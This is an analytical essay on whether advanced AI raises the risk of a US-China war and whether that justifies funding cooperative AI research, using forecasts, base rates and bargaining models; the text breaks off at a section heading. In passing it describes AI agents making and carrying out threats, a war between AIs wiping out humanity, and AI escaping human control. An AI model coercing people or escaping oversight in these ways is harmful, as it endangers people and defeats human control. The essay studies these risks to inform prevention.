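# The risk of AI-triggered war between the United States and China as a reason to fund cooperative AI research

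## The argument and the terms it uses

Cooperative AI is a field of research on helping AI systems and the people who use them reach and keep mutually beneficial agreements. AI conflict research consists of the part of that field, and some related theory, that aims to prevent costly conflict involving advanced AI, such as wars and carried-out threats. People who wanted to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale did much of the early work on AI conflict. A donor who gives suffering no special weight might still have a reason to fund this research, because advanced AI may make a war between the United States and China more likely, such a war might threaten humanity's survival, and research on cooperation might reduce the danger. How much funding this justifies depends on how likely and how large each of these effects is.

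### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, an analysis for philanthropic donors, includes a permanent collapse of global civilization and a complete halt in growth and progress in its definition. A war that killed several hundred million people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be among the worst events in history, but it would not meet this definition. It might still be an existential risk factor, something that raises existential risk by making other dangers worse, whether or not it could end humanity by itself.

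A great power is a state that can project military and economic power across the world. Founders Pledge expects the United States and China to be great powers this century, and possibly India and Russia. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) named the field of cooperative AI in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and defined it as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, improve their joint welfare. They grouped the necessary abilities under four headings: understanding other agents' beliefs and incentives, communicating despite mistrust, making commitments that hold even when there is a temptation to break them, and building institutions that support the other three. One of their examples was a pandemic,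 in which countries need to believe each other's reports of an outbreak and need some assurance that promises to share supplies will be kept once the crisis begins.

These abilities also have harmful uses. For example, an agent that can commit to honoring an agreement can also commit to carrying out a threat. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, therefore looks for work that improves cooperation more than it improves deception or coercion.

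"Conflict" has a broader meaning than "war" in this literature. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any outcome, among parties whose interests partly overlap, that could be made better for at least one of them without making another worse off. War usually qualifies. For example, two states that fight over a territory and end up dividing it would both have gained from agreeing on the same division beforehand. Legal disputes and overfished lakes also qualify, so much of what the field studies has little to do with survival.

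### Why the research began with suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a British charity that studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI. It states on its *About us* page that suffering, especially extreme suffering, "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". This is a suffering-focused view, meaning it gives special weight to preventing suffering.

The center particularly feared that powerful AI agents would make threats and carry them out. A threat works best when it involves what the target most wants to avoid, so an agent bargaining with someone who cares about the suffering of others has a reason to threaten to cause suffering. If the target refuses, the agent may have a reason to carry out the threat so that its later threats stay credible. An AI system in control of vast resources would have far greater means than human extortionists and might cause suffering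 on an unprecedented scale.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out the center's research program. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The program covered destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas, in which everyone does better if all cooperate but individuals can have incentives not to. Clifton noted that carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, because doing the harm takes resources and sometimes risks retaliation. Both sides would then gain from a way to avoid that outcome, so research on cooperation could plausibly help with extortion.

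The Center on Long-Term Risk has kept this motive. Taylor's main concern in *Measurement Research Agenda*, the center's later plan for tracking dangerous properties of AI systems, was the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between such systems. The center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) again presented work on conflict and cooperation as a way to reduce risks of astronomical suffering.

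In a 2021 post, however, the Center on Long-Term Risk made the broader claim that more cooperative AI systems would be "robustly valuable for everybody interested in shaping the long-run future". It argued that even someone who did not care about suffering could want less conflict, because conflict can be a direct existential risk, can be an existential risk factor, and can waste so many resources that civilization falls far short of its potential.

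Two qualifications in the post matter a great deal for a donor concerned with extinction. The center thought the case for preventing catastrophic conflict was clearer on suffering-focused views than on more common ones. It also assumed, without arguing for it, that the chance of catastrophic conflict involving AI was high enough to deserve concern. Even if the broad claim is right, it shows only that the work has some value, and research with some value on every ethical view can still be a poor use of money on most of them.

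The center cited two other agendas from 2020 as examples of work with different motives. In one, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues argued from the general benefits of cooperation. They listed disarmament and the avoidance of nuclear war among global problems with stakes in the trillions of dollars or millions of lives, though they said these would not be the field's immediate focus. Dafoe had already argued in a 2017 talk that AI could destabilize international politics and pose existential risks, but the 2020 paper used war mainly to illustrate how valuable better cooperation might be.

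The other agenda, Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), focused on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because of its "relative concreteness" and because people broadly agree that it matters. Critch and Krueger examined 29 directions of AI research for their potential to make human survival more likely. Their scheme ranges from one person delegating a task to one AI system to many people or institutions delegating to many systems, and problems of cooperation fall mostly at the many-to-many end. They were concerned with extinction caused by AI development going wrong, and mentioned nuclear winter as a separate path. They declined to argue that extinction from AI was likely or to rank the research directions. Neither agenda was meant to show that cooperation research is a good way to spend money on preventing a great-power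 war.

The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk have overlapped more in their funding than in their reasoning. The foundation was announced in May 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. Its website now credits that commitment to Macroscopic Ventures, which is also a donor to the Center on Long-Term Risk.

### What changes when suffering gets no special weight

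The weight someone gives to suffering can greatly change the value they assign to a future. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flourishing future has a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A future in which AI systems carry out threats on an astronomical scale might then have a value of −1 for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, and −1,000 for someone with a strongly suffering-focused view.

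Suppose one program cuts one percentage point from the chance of extinction, and another cuts a hundredth of a percentage point from the chance of the future in which threats are carried out. In both cases, the chance of a flourishing future rises by the same amount.

| Program | Value with equal weights | Value with a strong weight on suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents extinction | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |
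| Prevents carried-out threats | 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002 | 0.0001 × 1,001 ≈ 0.1 |

With equal weights, preventing extinction is worth 50 times as much as preventing the threats. With the strong weight on suffering, preventing the threats is worth about ten times as much as preventing extinction, although the change in probability is a hundred times smaller. Some people with suffering-focused views would widen the gap further. They may see little value in preventing extinction, because humanity's survival also makes astronomical suffering possible.

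The donor with equal weights still counts outcomes worse than extinction, but weighs them by probability and size, as with extinction or any other disaster. A remote possibility of extreme suffering is therefore no longer enough by itself to make the case for funding.

To a donor worried about extinction, conflict matters because it kills people and cuts off the future. Of the three reasons the Center on Long-Term Risk gives everybody else, the two about existential risk still apply in full. The third, waste, applies only when the loss is permanent and drastic, so an expensive standoff between two great powers that eventually ended would not count. The donor may also favor different research topics. A technique that made carried-out threats less cruel could be extremely valuable to the center, but the donor would value it only to the extent that it also kept people alive.

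### The argument in four links

The case from extinction risk consists of four claims:

1. Advanced AI raises the chance of a war between the United States and China.
2. Such a war could end humanity, or could make other existential catastrophes more likely.
3. Technical research on cooperation can lower that danger.
4. It does so at a better rate than other uses of the same money.

The first three multiply. Let *w* be the amount by which AI raises the probability of the war, and let *e* be the probability that the war leads to an existential catastrophe that would not have happened otherwise. If a research program costs *c* dollars and removes a share *r* of the resulting danger, the reduction in existential risk per dollar is

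*w* × *e* × *r* ÷ *c*.

The first three claims can all be true and the reduction in risk still be very small. If *w* and *e* are both 5% and *r* is 1% (again, invented figures), the program lowers existential risk by 1 in 40,000. That is not obviously negligible. If the catastrophe is extinction, it amounts to 200,000 of the roughly eight billion people now alive in expectation, not counting later generations. But the same multiplication applies to every other program that reduces extinction risk, so a donor also has to assess the fourth claim. Some AI safety researchers doubt that claim because they think other technical work aims more directly at likelier disasters.

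The quantities also depend on one another. If AI led to war because both governments believed that the winner would dominate the world, they might fight harder than they would over an island, which would make *e* higher than for an average war between great powers. A research program might aim to lower *e* instead of *w*, for example by making it easier to stop a war that had already begun.

### Which wars and whose conflicts

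The first claim is about wars that AI helps to cause, whether or not anyone uses AI to fight them. If the United States or China fired ordinary missiles at the other's data centers because it feared that its rival was about to build superintelligence, AI would have caused that war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. A war over Taiwan fought for reasons older than modern AI would add nothing to *w*, even if both sides used AI to find targets and steer drones.

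Some cases fit both descriptions. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI systems which gather intelligence, recommend actions or make decisions in military command could cause rapid, unintended escalation. A border clash that AI did not start might then become a major war because of AI. The test is whether the war would have happened, or grown as large, without the AI.

AI could also prevent wars. Hammond and colleagues mention systems that search for settlements, monitor agreements or act as mediators, so *w* has to be a net figure and could in principle be negative. The research might also avert a war whose causes had nothing to do with AI, for example by producing a better method of monitoring agreements. A calculation that starts from the danger AI adds will miss that benefit.

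A conflict among AI systems also differs from a conflict among the states that use them. The Center on Long-Term Risk mostly studies AI systems that bargain with each other. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes one of the Center's current lines of work, on changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. One of DiGiovanni's hypothetical cases is a war between AIs that wipes out humanity, so this kind of conflict could matter for extinction. But those AIs need not belong to governments, and a war between them need not be a war between the United States and China.

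Even if every AI system were intent-aligned, meaning that it tried to do what its overseers wanted, that would not be enough to prevent conflict. Two such systems working for hostile governments would each pursue its own government's aims, and Hammond and colleagues observe that alignment with different actors does not prevent conflict when the actors' interests diverge. The Center on Long-Term Risk made a similar point in 2021. It listed five causes of conflict and said that four of them, including uncertainty about a rival's resolve and the inability to make a credible promise, could lead to catastrophe between systems aligned with their own principals. This is the main reason to think that cooperation research might add something to alignment research.

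How much cooperative AI research adds to preventing a war between states depends on what the AI systems are doing. Governments might let them negotiate or command forces. Research on how AI agents bargain would then bear directly on whether war breaks out. Governments might instead use them only as advisers. Clifton included this possibility in the 2020 agenda, noting that catastrophic failures of cooperation can also occur among people with narrow but powerful AI tools. Or officials might fear AI but make every decision themselves. Research on bargaining between machines would then help only if it gave those officials something they would use, such as a way to check that a rival was keeping an agreement.

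## How likely a great-power war is

Published estimates of the chance of a great-power war this century run from about one in four to four in five. Much of the spread arises because forecasters interpret the same history differently and disagree about what counts as a great-power war. Very few have tried to estimate how much AI adds to the risk.

### Estimates from past wars

Over the past 500 years, about two great-power wars have broken out per century. Stephen Clare starts from this count in 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a guide to the problem for people choosing a career. Suppose the risk is 2% every year, and what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of 80 years without a war is then 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20%, and the chance of at least one war is

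1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 80%.

The count is less reliable than the arithmetic. It goes back to the political scientists Jack Levy and Joshua Goldstein, who were counting "general wars". Levy uses that term only for wars that involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and cause more than 1,000 battle deaths per million people. He also compared seven studies of such wars, whose counts average only 1.5 per century. At that rate, the 80-year probability falls to 70%.

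A war between the United States and China alone might not qualify as a general war. The count also leaves out smaller wars between great powers, such as the Korean War of 1950–53, in which American and Chinese soldiers fought each other. Two per century is therefore probably too low a rate for great-power wars of every size, and it is weak evidence of how likely the United States and China are to fight.

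Clare did not settle on 80%, because no general war has broken out since 1945. His adjustment divides belief between two hypotheses. Under constant risk, the yearly chance is still 2%. Under durable peace, something changed after 1945 and cut the yearly chance by 80%, to 0.4%. Setting aside the length of the peace itself, Clare gave constant risk a 65% chance of being right and durable peace 35%. The calculation then has three steps:

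1. The chance of 77 years without a war, from 1945 to 2022, is 0.98⁷⁷ ≈ 21% under constant risk and 0.996⁷⁷ ≈ 73% under durable peace.
2. Multiplying these by the starting beliefs gives 0.65 × 0.21 ≈ 0.14 and 0.35 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26. After rescaling so that they add up to one, constant risk has a probability of about 35% and durable peace about 65%.
3. Over the next 77 years, the chance of a war is 79% under constant risk and 27% under durable peace. The weighted average is about 45%.

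Clare tried other starting probabilities for constant risk. Starting at 80% raises the result to 55%, and starting at 40% lowers it to 35%. The size of the cut in yearly risk assumed under durable peace matters about as much. The record of wars doesn't establish 80% as the right figure, and with a 95% cut the same three steps would give 29%.

A 45% chance of war over 77 years corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.8% a year, which gives a 19% chance of a war between 2023 and 2050. In the guide, Clare also assumes a constant yearly probability but puts the chance at 22%. That figure may have come from the two hypotheses, which give 21% or 22%, depending on whether 2050 counts. In that calculation, the yearly risk starts at about 1% and falls with each further year of peace, as durable peace becomes more believable.

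Clare's own forecast is higher, at about one in three before 2050. A footnote gives the figure as 30% and defines the event as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. The 30% forecast is equivalent to about 1.3% a year. The threshold is much lower than Levy's, since the Korean War would have met it. Clare considers a third world war or widespread use of nuclear weapons much less likely.

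Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety discussed Clare's 45% estimate for this century and reached a lower combined estimate of 23.5%. Among other things, they considered that nuclear weapons had changed the incentives for war.

### Whether great-power war has become rarer

Much of the disagreement is about why the great powers have avoided a general war since 1945. The base rate from before 1945 still applies if they avoided one mostly by luck, but not if the world has changed in a lasting way.

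Nuclear deterrence is the explanation that bears most directly on the United States and China. A nuclear-armed state can do so much damage to an attacker that starting a war with it makes no sense. The political scientist Greg Cashman, reviewing research on the causes of war, wrote that most scholars think nuclear weapons vastly reduce the chance of war between two states that have them. But India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought a small war in 1999. Nuclear-armed states also get into crises and armed clashes with each other, though they seem to take care not to let these escalate.

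Trade gives both countries something to lose from a war. John Oneal and Bruce Russett estimated that moving a pair of countries from the 10th to the 90th percentile of economic interdependence cuts their risk of a deadly dispute by 32%. They put the reduction from growing trade between the United States and China at 27%. Clare suspects that these estimates are too high, partly because trade, wealth and democracy tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Even if the estimates are right, a reduction of about a quarter could not make a 2% yearly risk negligible. World trade was also at a record high just before the First World War.

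The evidence that democracy reduces war is stronger, but it is the least relevant here. Democracies have almost never fought each other, and the share of countries that are democracies has risen from under 10% in 1945 to about half. But China is not a democracy, and neither was the Soviet Union, so democracy cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly during the Cold War.

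In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued against the idea that war is in decline. He counted how often pairs of states that could plausibly fight each other had exchanged fire, and found no clear downward trend since the early 19th century. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any period except the world wars. The rate fell around 2000, but only to about its late-1800s level.

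There are two good reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the Correlates of War data include only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, because a state had to have senior diplomats in Britain and France to qualify. A dataset with looser rules has 135. Europe had also just entered a few unusually peaceful decades after the Napoleonic Wars, so comparing it with the whole world now could hide a real decline. Second, great-power wars make up only about 4% of all wars, so their rate could have dropped sharply without a visible effect on the total.

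The long peace is therefore weak evidence that the risk of war has declined. On Clare's figures, 77 years without a general war are about 3.5 times as likely under durable peace as under constant risk, which should sway someone who was undecided but does not settle the matter. At a constant risk of 2% a year, the chance of an unbroken peace would drop below 5%, a common threshold in statistics, only after 148 years, in 2093. The record is even less useful for measuring the size of a decline, because it fits a 95% cut in the yearly risk only slightly better than an 80% cut.

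Near misses also weaken the evidence that great-power war has become less likely. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it. The spy plane turned back before the fighters met. A few such episodes could have ended in war without any change in deterrence, trade or institutions, and the Cold War would then be evidence that great-power war remains likely.

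### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can also consider factors that a base rate leaves out, such as the state of relations over Taiwan. Metaculus, a website where people enter probabilities for future events, combines their forecasts and gives more weight to users with better track records. Clare's guide quotes Metaculus forecasts from 2023, some of which have since changed considerably.

The main forecast of a war between the United States and China comes from the Metaculus question *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (TomL 2021). To count, a war must cause at least 1,000 battle deaths within a calendar year. Metaculus users put the chance at 17% in June 2023, 9% in December 2024 (with 433 forecasters), and 15% in November 2025.

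A much larger group of about 3,300 people has answered Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* To count, a war must kill at least 10 million people and involve countries that account for at least 30% of the world's economic output or half its population. A country is involved if it suffers or directly inflicts at least 1,000 deaths in combat. Manifold, another forecasting site, has a market called *When will "World War Three" start?* that uses the same two conditions, copied from the Metaculus question.

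| Event | Deadline | Probability | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active warfare between the US and China | Before 2027 | 2.5% | 294 | November 2025 |
| US-China war (1,000 battle deaths in a year) | Before 2035 | 15% | 575 | November 2025 |
| US-China war | Before 2050 | 15% | 60 | November 2025 |
| US-China armed conflict with at least 100 deaths | Before 2050 | 49% | 87 | October 2025 |
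| US-Russia war | Before 2050 | 10% | 406 | October 2025 |
| World war with at least 10 million deaths | Before 2050 | 22% | about 3,300 | September 2026 |

These numbers do not fit together well. A US-China war must be at least as likely by 2050 as by 2035, and the two probabilities can be equal only if nearly all the risk falls in the next decade. If the yearly risk implied by 15% before 2035 stayed constant, the total risk before 2050 would be about 35%. The 2050 forecast comes from only 60 people, so it deserves less weight. It is also odd that a war with 10 million deaths is forecast as more likely than a US-China war with 1,000. A world war need not include both countries, but it is hard to see one killing that many people very often without them.

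The estimated likelihood depends heavily on how severe a conflict must be to count. Users thought fighting between the United States and China that killed 100 people by 2050 was about as likely as not, but they thought a war was much less likely. A collision at sea followed by a few days of shooting could kill 100 people, which would be a terrible crisis but would pose little direct threat to humanity's survival.

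A poorly drawn definition can make a forecasting question resolve early. *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (Barnett, 2020) counted a war between any two of the ten countries with the largest military budgets. In 2023 the median forecast was 2048. Metaculus resolved the question with a date of April 21, 2024, although no two of the United States, China, Russia and India were at war then, probably because Ukraine's wartime spending had put it in the top ten alongside Russia.

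The world-war forecast has been steady. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), a blog post on prediction sites, recorded it at 22%. It was 20% in March 2023 and 22% again by October 2025. A forecast with a fixed deadline should fall as years pass without the event. Because this one has not, the implied annual risk has risen from about 0.9% to 1%. The forecast for a US-Russia war was 20% in 2023, but in October 2025 users answering Stevens's *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021) put it at 10%.

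It is unclear how far to trust any of these numbers over 10 or 25 years. *Long range subjective probability* compared forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997, over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise gave no advantage, and nobody knows whether a US-China war is one of them.

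### What experts say in surveys

Recent expert surveys are more alarming than the forecasting sites. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in November and December 2025. More than 40% expected a world war, meaning a multifront conflict among great powers, within ten years. Of these, 43% thought it would most likely start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. Of all respondents, 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50% two years earlier.

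The 40% is the share of people who answered yes, not a probability of war. If everyone in the sample had thought the chance was 45%, nobody should have said yes, and at 55% everybody should have. The result shows that a large minority considered a world war more likely than not, which is far more pessimistic than Metaculus, but it does not show what the group as a whole thought the odds were. Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025) reported 40% for the previous survey, so the share has hardly changed.

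About half of the 447 respondents were American, and roughly three-quarters were men. Only 22% expected anyone to use a nuclear weapon by 2036, so at least a sixth of the sample must have expected a world war among great powers without nuclear weapons. Such a war would pose much less risk of extinction than the term "world war" suggests.

For *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025), the Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, asked about 15,000 officials, academics and other experts in November 2025 about the year ahead, and about 620 replied. They gave an even chance that Chinese pressure on Taiwan would lead to a severe crisis involving the United States in 2026. Most crises end without war, so the implied chance of war is lower. The respondents thought an armed confrontation in the South China Sea involving China and the United States was unlikely. Because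 only about 4% of those contacted replied, the survey may overrepresent people who worry about conflict.

An older survey, by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century, asked 50 experts for probabilities over the following 20 years. The median estimates were 10% for a conflict between the United States and China and 5% for a nuclear war killing more than 80 million people. Clare gives these figures little weight because the organizers did not publish who the experts were, how far they disagreed or exactly what would have counted as either event.

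Chinese experts may judge the risk differently. Yan Xuetong, a scholar of international relations at Tsinghua University, expects intense but managed competition up to 2035 and a lower risk of direct war. Yan (2026), a summary of a new book on the decade, describes much of the rivalry moving into cyberspace, digital technology and AI. By Yan's own count, 82.3% of an earlier set of ten-year predictions came true. One scholar's forecast cannot outweigh a survey of hundreds, but it is useful here because nearly all the other estimates come from Western organizations and largely Western respondents.

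### How much of the risk comes from AI

Only the part of the risk that AI adds counts toward *w*, and none of these figures isolates it. Clare treats an AI race as one reason to worry about war but puts no separate number on it. The Council on Foreign Relations left broad technological trends out of its yearly survey because they are too hard to judge over twelve months. In a separate questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, the Council asks experts to rank four possible AI futures by how stabilizing they would be, which it defines partly by the likelihood of great-power conflict. The rankings can show which futures experts fear most but don't measure how many percentage points AI adds to the risk of war.

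The closest thing to a direct estimate comes from the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* In November 2024, 36 forecasters put the chance at 10%. By October 2025, there were 60 forecasters and the figure was 8%.

The general forecast of 22% before 2050 works out to about 5% for an average five-year period. If the 8% forecast covers only the five years after AGI, the yearly risk in those years is about 60% higher than average. But the words "will there have been" could also include the years before AGI. If AGI came in 2030, the 8% would then cover about ten years, for which the general forecast implies about 10%, so there would be no sign that AGI raises the risk.

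Neither reading isolates the effect of AI. The general forecast already includes AI, and Metaculus users list the approach of AGI among the factors that raise it, so the years around AGI are being compared with an average that partly reflects AGI. Sixty people is also a small group for a question this hard.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a larger survey on AI and catastrophe more generally. AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) and members of the public took part in May and June 2026. One question was about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 5% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.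 The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one.

The 67% doesn't necessarily apply to the risk of war, because these catastrophes could include engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape human control, and AI's share of those dangers may be very different from its share of the danger of war. The threshold of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, also excludes almost any great-power war. But the survey shows that these experts expect the pace of AI progress to matter a great deal for the worst outcomes, and a forecast of war risk under the same two scenarios would be very useful.

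Without an estimate of how much AI would raise the risk of war, we can only assume an increase and calculate its effect. Suppose that without advanced AI, the chance of a US-China war would be 1% a year, which is between the 0.7% implied by the Metaculus forecast for 2050 and the 1.8% implied by the one for 2035. The chance of war over the 24 years from 2027 to 2050 would then be 21%. The table shows how many percentage points AI would add to this if it raised the yearly risk for the whole period or for only ten years.

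| Yearly risk with AI | Added by 2050 if the rise lasts 24 years | Added by 2050 if the rise lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (a tenth higher) | 2 points | 1 point |
| 1.5% (half as high again) | 9 points | 4 points |
| 2% (doubled) | 17 points | 8 points |

How long an increase in the risk of war lasts matters roughly as much as its size. If the increase ended after ten years, perhaps because one side had won the AI race or both had reached an agreement, it would add less than half as much total risk as a permanent one.

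Published forecasts already include whatever the forecasters expect from AI, so it makes more sense to subtract AI's share from a forecast than to add it on top. If the chance of a US-China war before 2035 is 15%, and AI accounts for a fifth of the risk in each year, the chance without AI would be about 12%, and AI would add about 3 percentage points (*w*). If AI accounts for half, *w* would be about 7 points. The 15% forecast moved by as much as 8 points in the three years up to late 2025, so a real change of 3 points would be hard to see in the forecasts.

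The Metaculus comparison is limited evidence, but it gives a rough range. If a 60% rise in risk applied to a US-China war as well as to a world war, and the starting risk were 1% a year, AI would add about 2 percentage points to the chance of war by 2050 if the rise lasted five years, and about 11 if it lasted the whole period. On the other reading of the question, AI would add nothing. The invented 5% used earlier for *w* falls within this range, but no published forecast supports choosing 5% over 1% or 10%.

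## How AI could lead the United States and China to choose war

The forecasts give little idea of how much AI adds to the risk of war, so the claim that it adds anything depends mostly on theory. In the standard political science theory, each government chooses war because it expects to do better by fighting than under any deal it could rely on. AI could also, through different mechanisms, turn a crisis into a war that neither government chose.

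### Why states fight when both could do better

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war. War destroys lives and property, so two states that could roughly foresee its result would both gain by agreeing on that result in advance.

Suppose countries A and B dispute something with a total value of 1, such as territory or influence. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. On average, A gets *p* − *a* from fighting and B gets 1 − *p* − *b*. Both countries then prefer peace to war whenever A's share, *x*, satisfies

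*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the combined cost of the war, so a suitable deal exists as long as war costs anything. If A has an even chance of winning and war costs each side 0.15, any deal that gives A a share between 0.35 and 0.65 is better for both sides than fighting.

In this model, a country that becomes weaker gets a worse deal but still prefers it to fighting. If A's chance of winning fell to 20%, for example, the range of acceptable deals would run from 0.05 to 0.35. A gradual shift of power toward the United States or China would therefore change what each could demand without necessarily leading to war.

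Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states might still fail to reach a deal. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other cannot check, and each has a reason to exaggerate, so neither can simply believe what the other says. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Fearon also considered disputes over something that cannot be divided, such as a holy site, but found this explanation less convincing because states can usually offer something else in exchange or even draw lots.

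AI projects involve a great deal of private information. Satellites can find a data center, and analysts can estimate its computing capacity, but neither can show which algorithms run there or how capable the resulting models are. Outsiders know even less if developers keep their best models for internal use. Spies inside the leading project would reduce this uncertainty, but they might also increase the risk of war by reporting that the rival was closer to a breakthrough than feared.

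*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by the American research organization RAND, contains opposing views on whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage expects racing to make companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. The editors add that competitive pressure may make openness less likely. This is a serious problem for Kreps's argument, because a fast race in secret would have the dangers of speed without giving either side better information about the other.

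Commitment problems are the greater worry. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that several apparently different causes of war involve the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A country that is about to become stronger cannot guarantee that it will later honor the terms it would accept today. Its rival may then start a preventive war, which is a war to stop the other country from becoming stronger.

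### A preventive war in numbers

Suppose the whole dispute is again worth 1, but only a tenth of that value accrues before the rival's breakthrough in AI. The other nine-tenths accrues afterwards. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now and a 5% chance after the breakthrough, and war costs each side 0.15. A war fought now settles who gets everything, early and late. The declining state compares two options:

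1. If it fights now, it gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.15 = 0.35 on average.
2. If it waits, the rival can hand over at most the 0.10 that accrues before the breakthrough. A later war over the remaining 0.90 would be worth 0.05 × 0.90 − 0.15 ≈ −0.11, which is worse than getting nothing. The rival therefore need not concede anything after the breakthrough, and waiting is worth at most 0.10.

The declining state attacks, although both sides would do better under a deal. The rival also gets only 0.35 from fighting, so it would promise the declining state a lasting share of 0.40 and keep 0.60. But it would have no reason to honor that promise after the breakthrough. Neither state in this example misjudges the other, and the attacker only wants to avoid losing what it could win today.

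The result depends heavily on the cost of war. At a cost of 0.45 to each side, fighting now yields only 0.05. The rival can offer more than that by conceding a little over half of the early value, so peace holds. The break-even cost, above which peace holds, is 0.40.

A slower transition to advanced AI can also reduce the incentive to attack, because it leaves more time for compensation that doesn't depend on trust. If half of the total value accrued before the breakthrough, the rival could offer up to 0.50 in advance, and the declining state would not attack even at a cost of 0.15.

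A smaller fall in power than the one in the example could also lead to war. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 40%, a later war would be worth 0.40 × 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.21 to it, so the rival would have to concede at least that much. Adding the early 0.10 makes waiting worth up to 0.31, which is still less than 0.35. This assumes that the rival can push the declining state down to the least it would accept. If bargaining after the breakthrough were more even, a shift this small would not cause a war.

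### Why AI might create this problem

AI's commitment problem could be unusually severe if countries fear that a rival will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that the rest of the world could no longer constrain the leader. A country with superintelligence might gain this advantage by outgrowing every other economy, inventing new weapons or finding a way to disarm its nuclear rivals. Treaties usually hold partly because a country that breaks them loses trade, allies and reputation. A country with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from these losses, so nobody could rely on the promises it made beforehand.

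The leading country's rival might not object to AI itself. If the leading country could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave other governments alone, most of those governments would surely prefer that to risking nuclear war. Without such a guarantee, they would have to depend on the leading country's goodwill.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used this reasoning to argue against an American race to superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). The usual case for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true and China's leaders know it, the same advantage gives them a strong reason to attack before the United States succeeds. Katzke and Futerman added the risks of losing control of the AI and of concentrating too much power at home, and concluded that the two countries would do better to restrain themselves together.

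Whether they would actually do so depends on what each would gain by cheating. Suppose joint restraint is worth 0.5 to each country. A country that races while the other holds back wins the whole prize, worth 1, unless it causes a disaster, worth −1. If the chance of disaster is *d*, racing alone is worth

(1 − *d*) − *d* = 1 − 2*d*.

If the chance of disaster is below 25%, each country does better by racing than by holding back, and is tempted to cheat even if it trusts the other. Above 25%, each prefers to hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman think the second case is closer to the truth. They call it a trust dilemma, and solving it is mainly a matter of each country assuring the other that it is holding back.

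RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theory paper from June 2026, begins with the more pessimistic case. In its simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates. "Wonder weapons", repeated interaction and the possibility of striking first each make the rivalry worse when added to the model. The result for repeated interaction is surprising because repetition often helps rivals cooperate by letting them punish cheating.

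Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, reach the opposite conclusion, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Game theory alone cannot settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on the payoffs each author chooses. The important question is how likely the two governments think a disaster is, and neither has published an estimate.

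### Limited attacks and deterrence by sabotage

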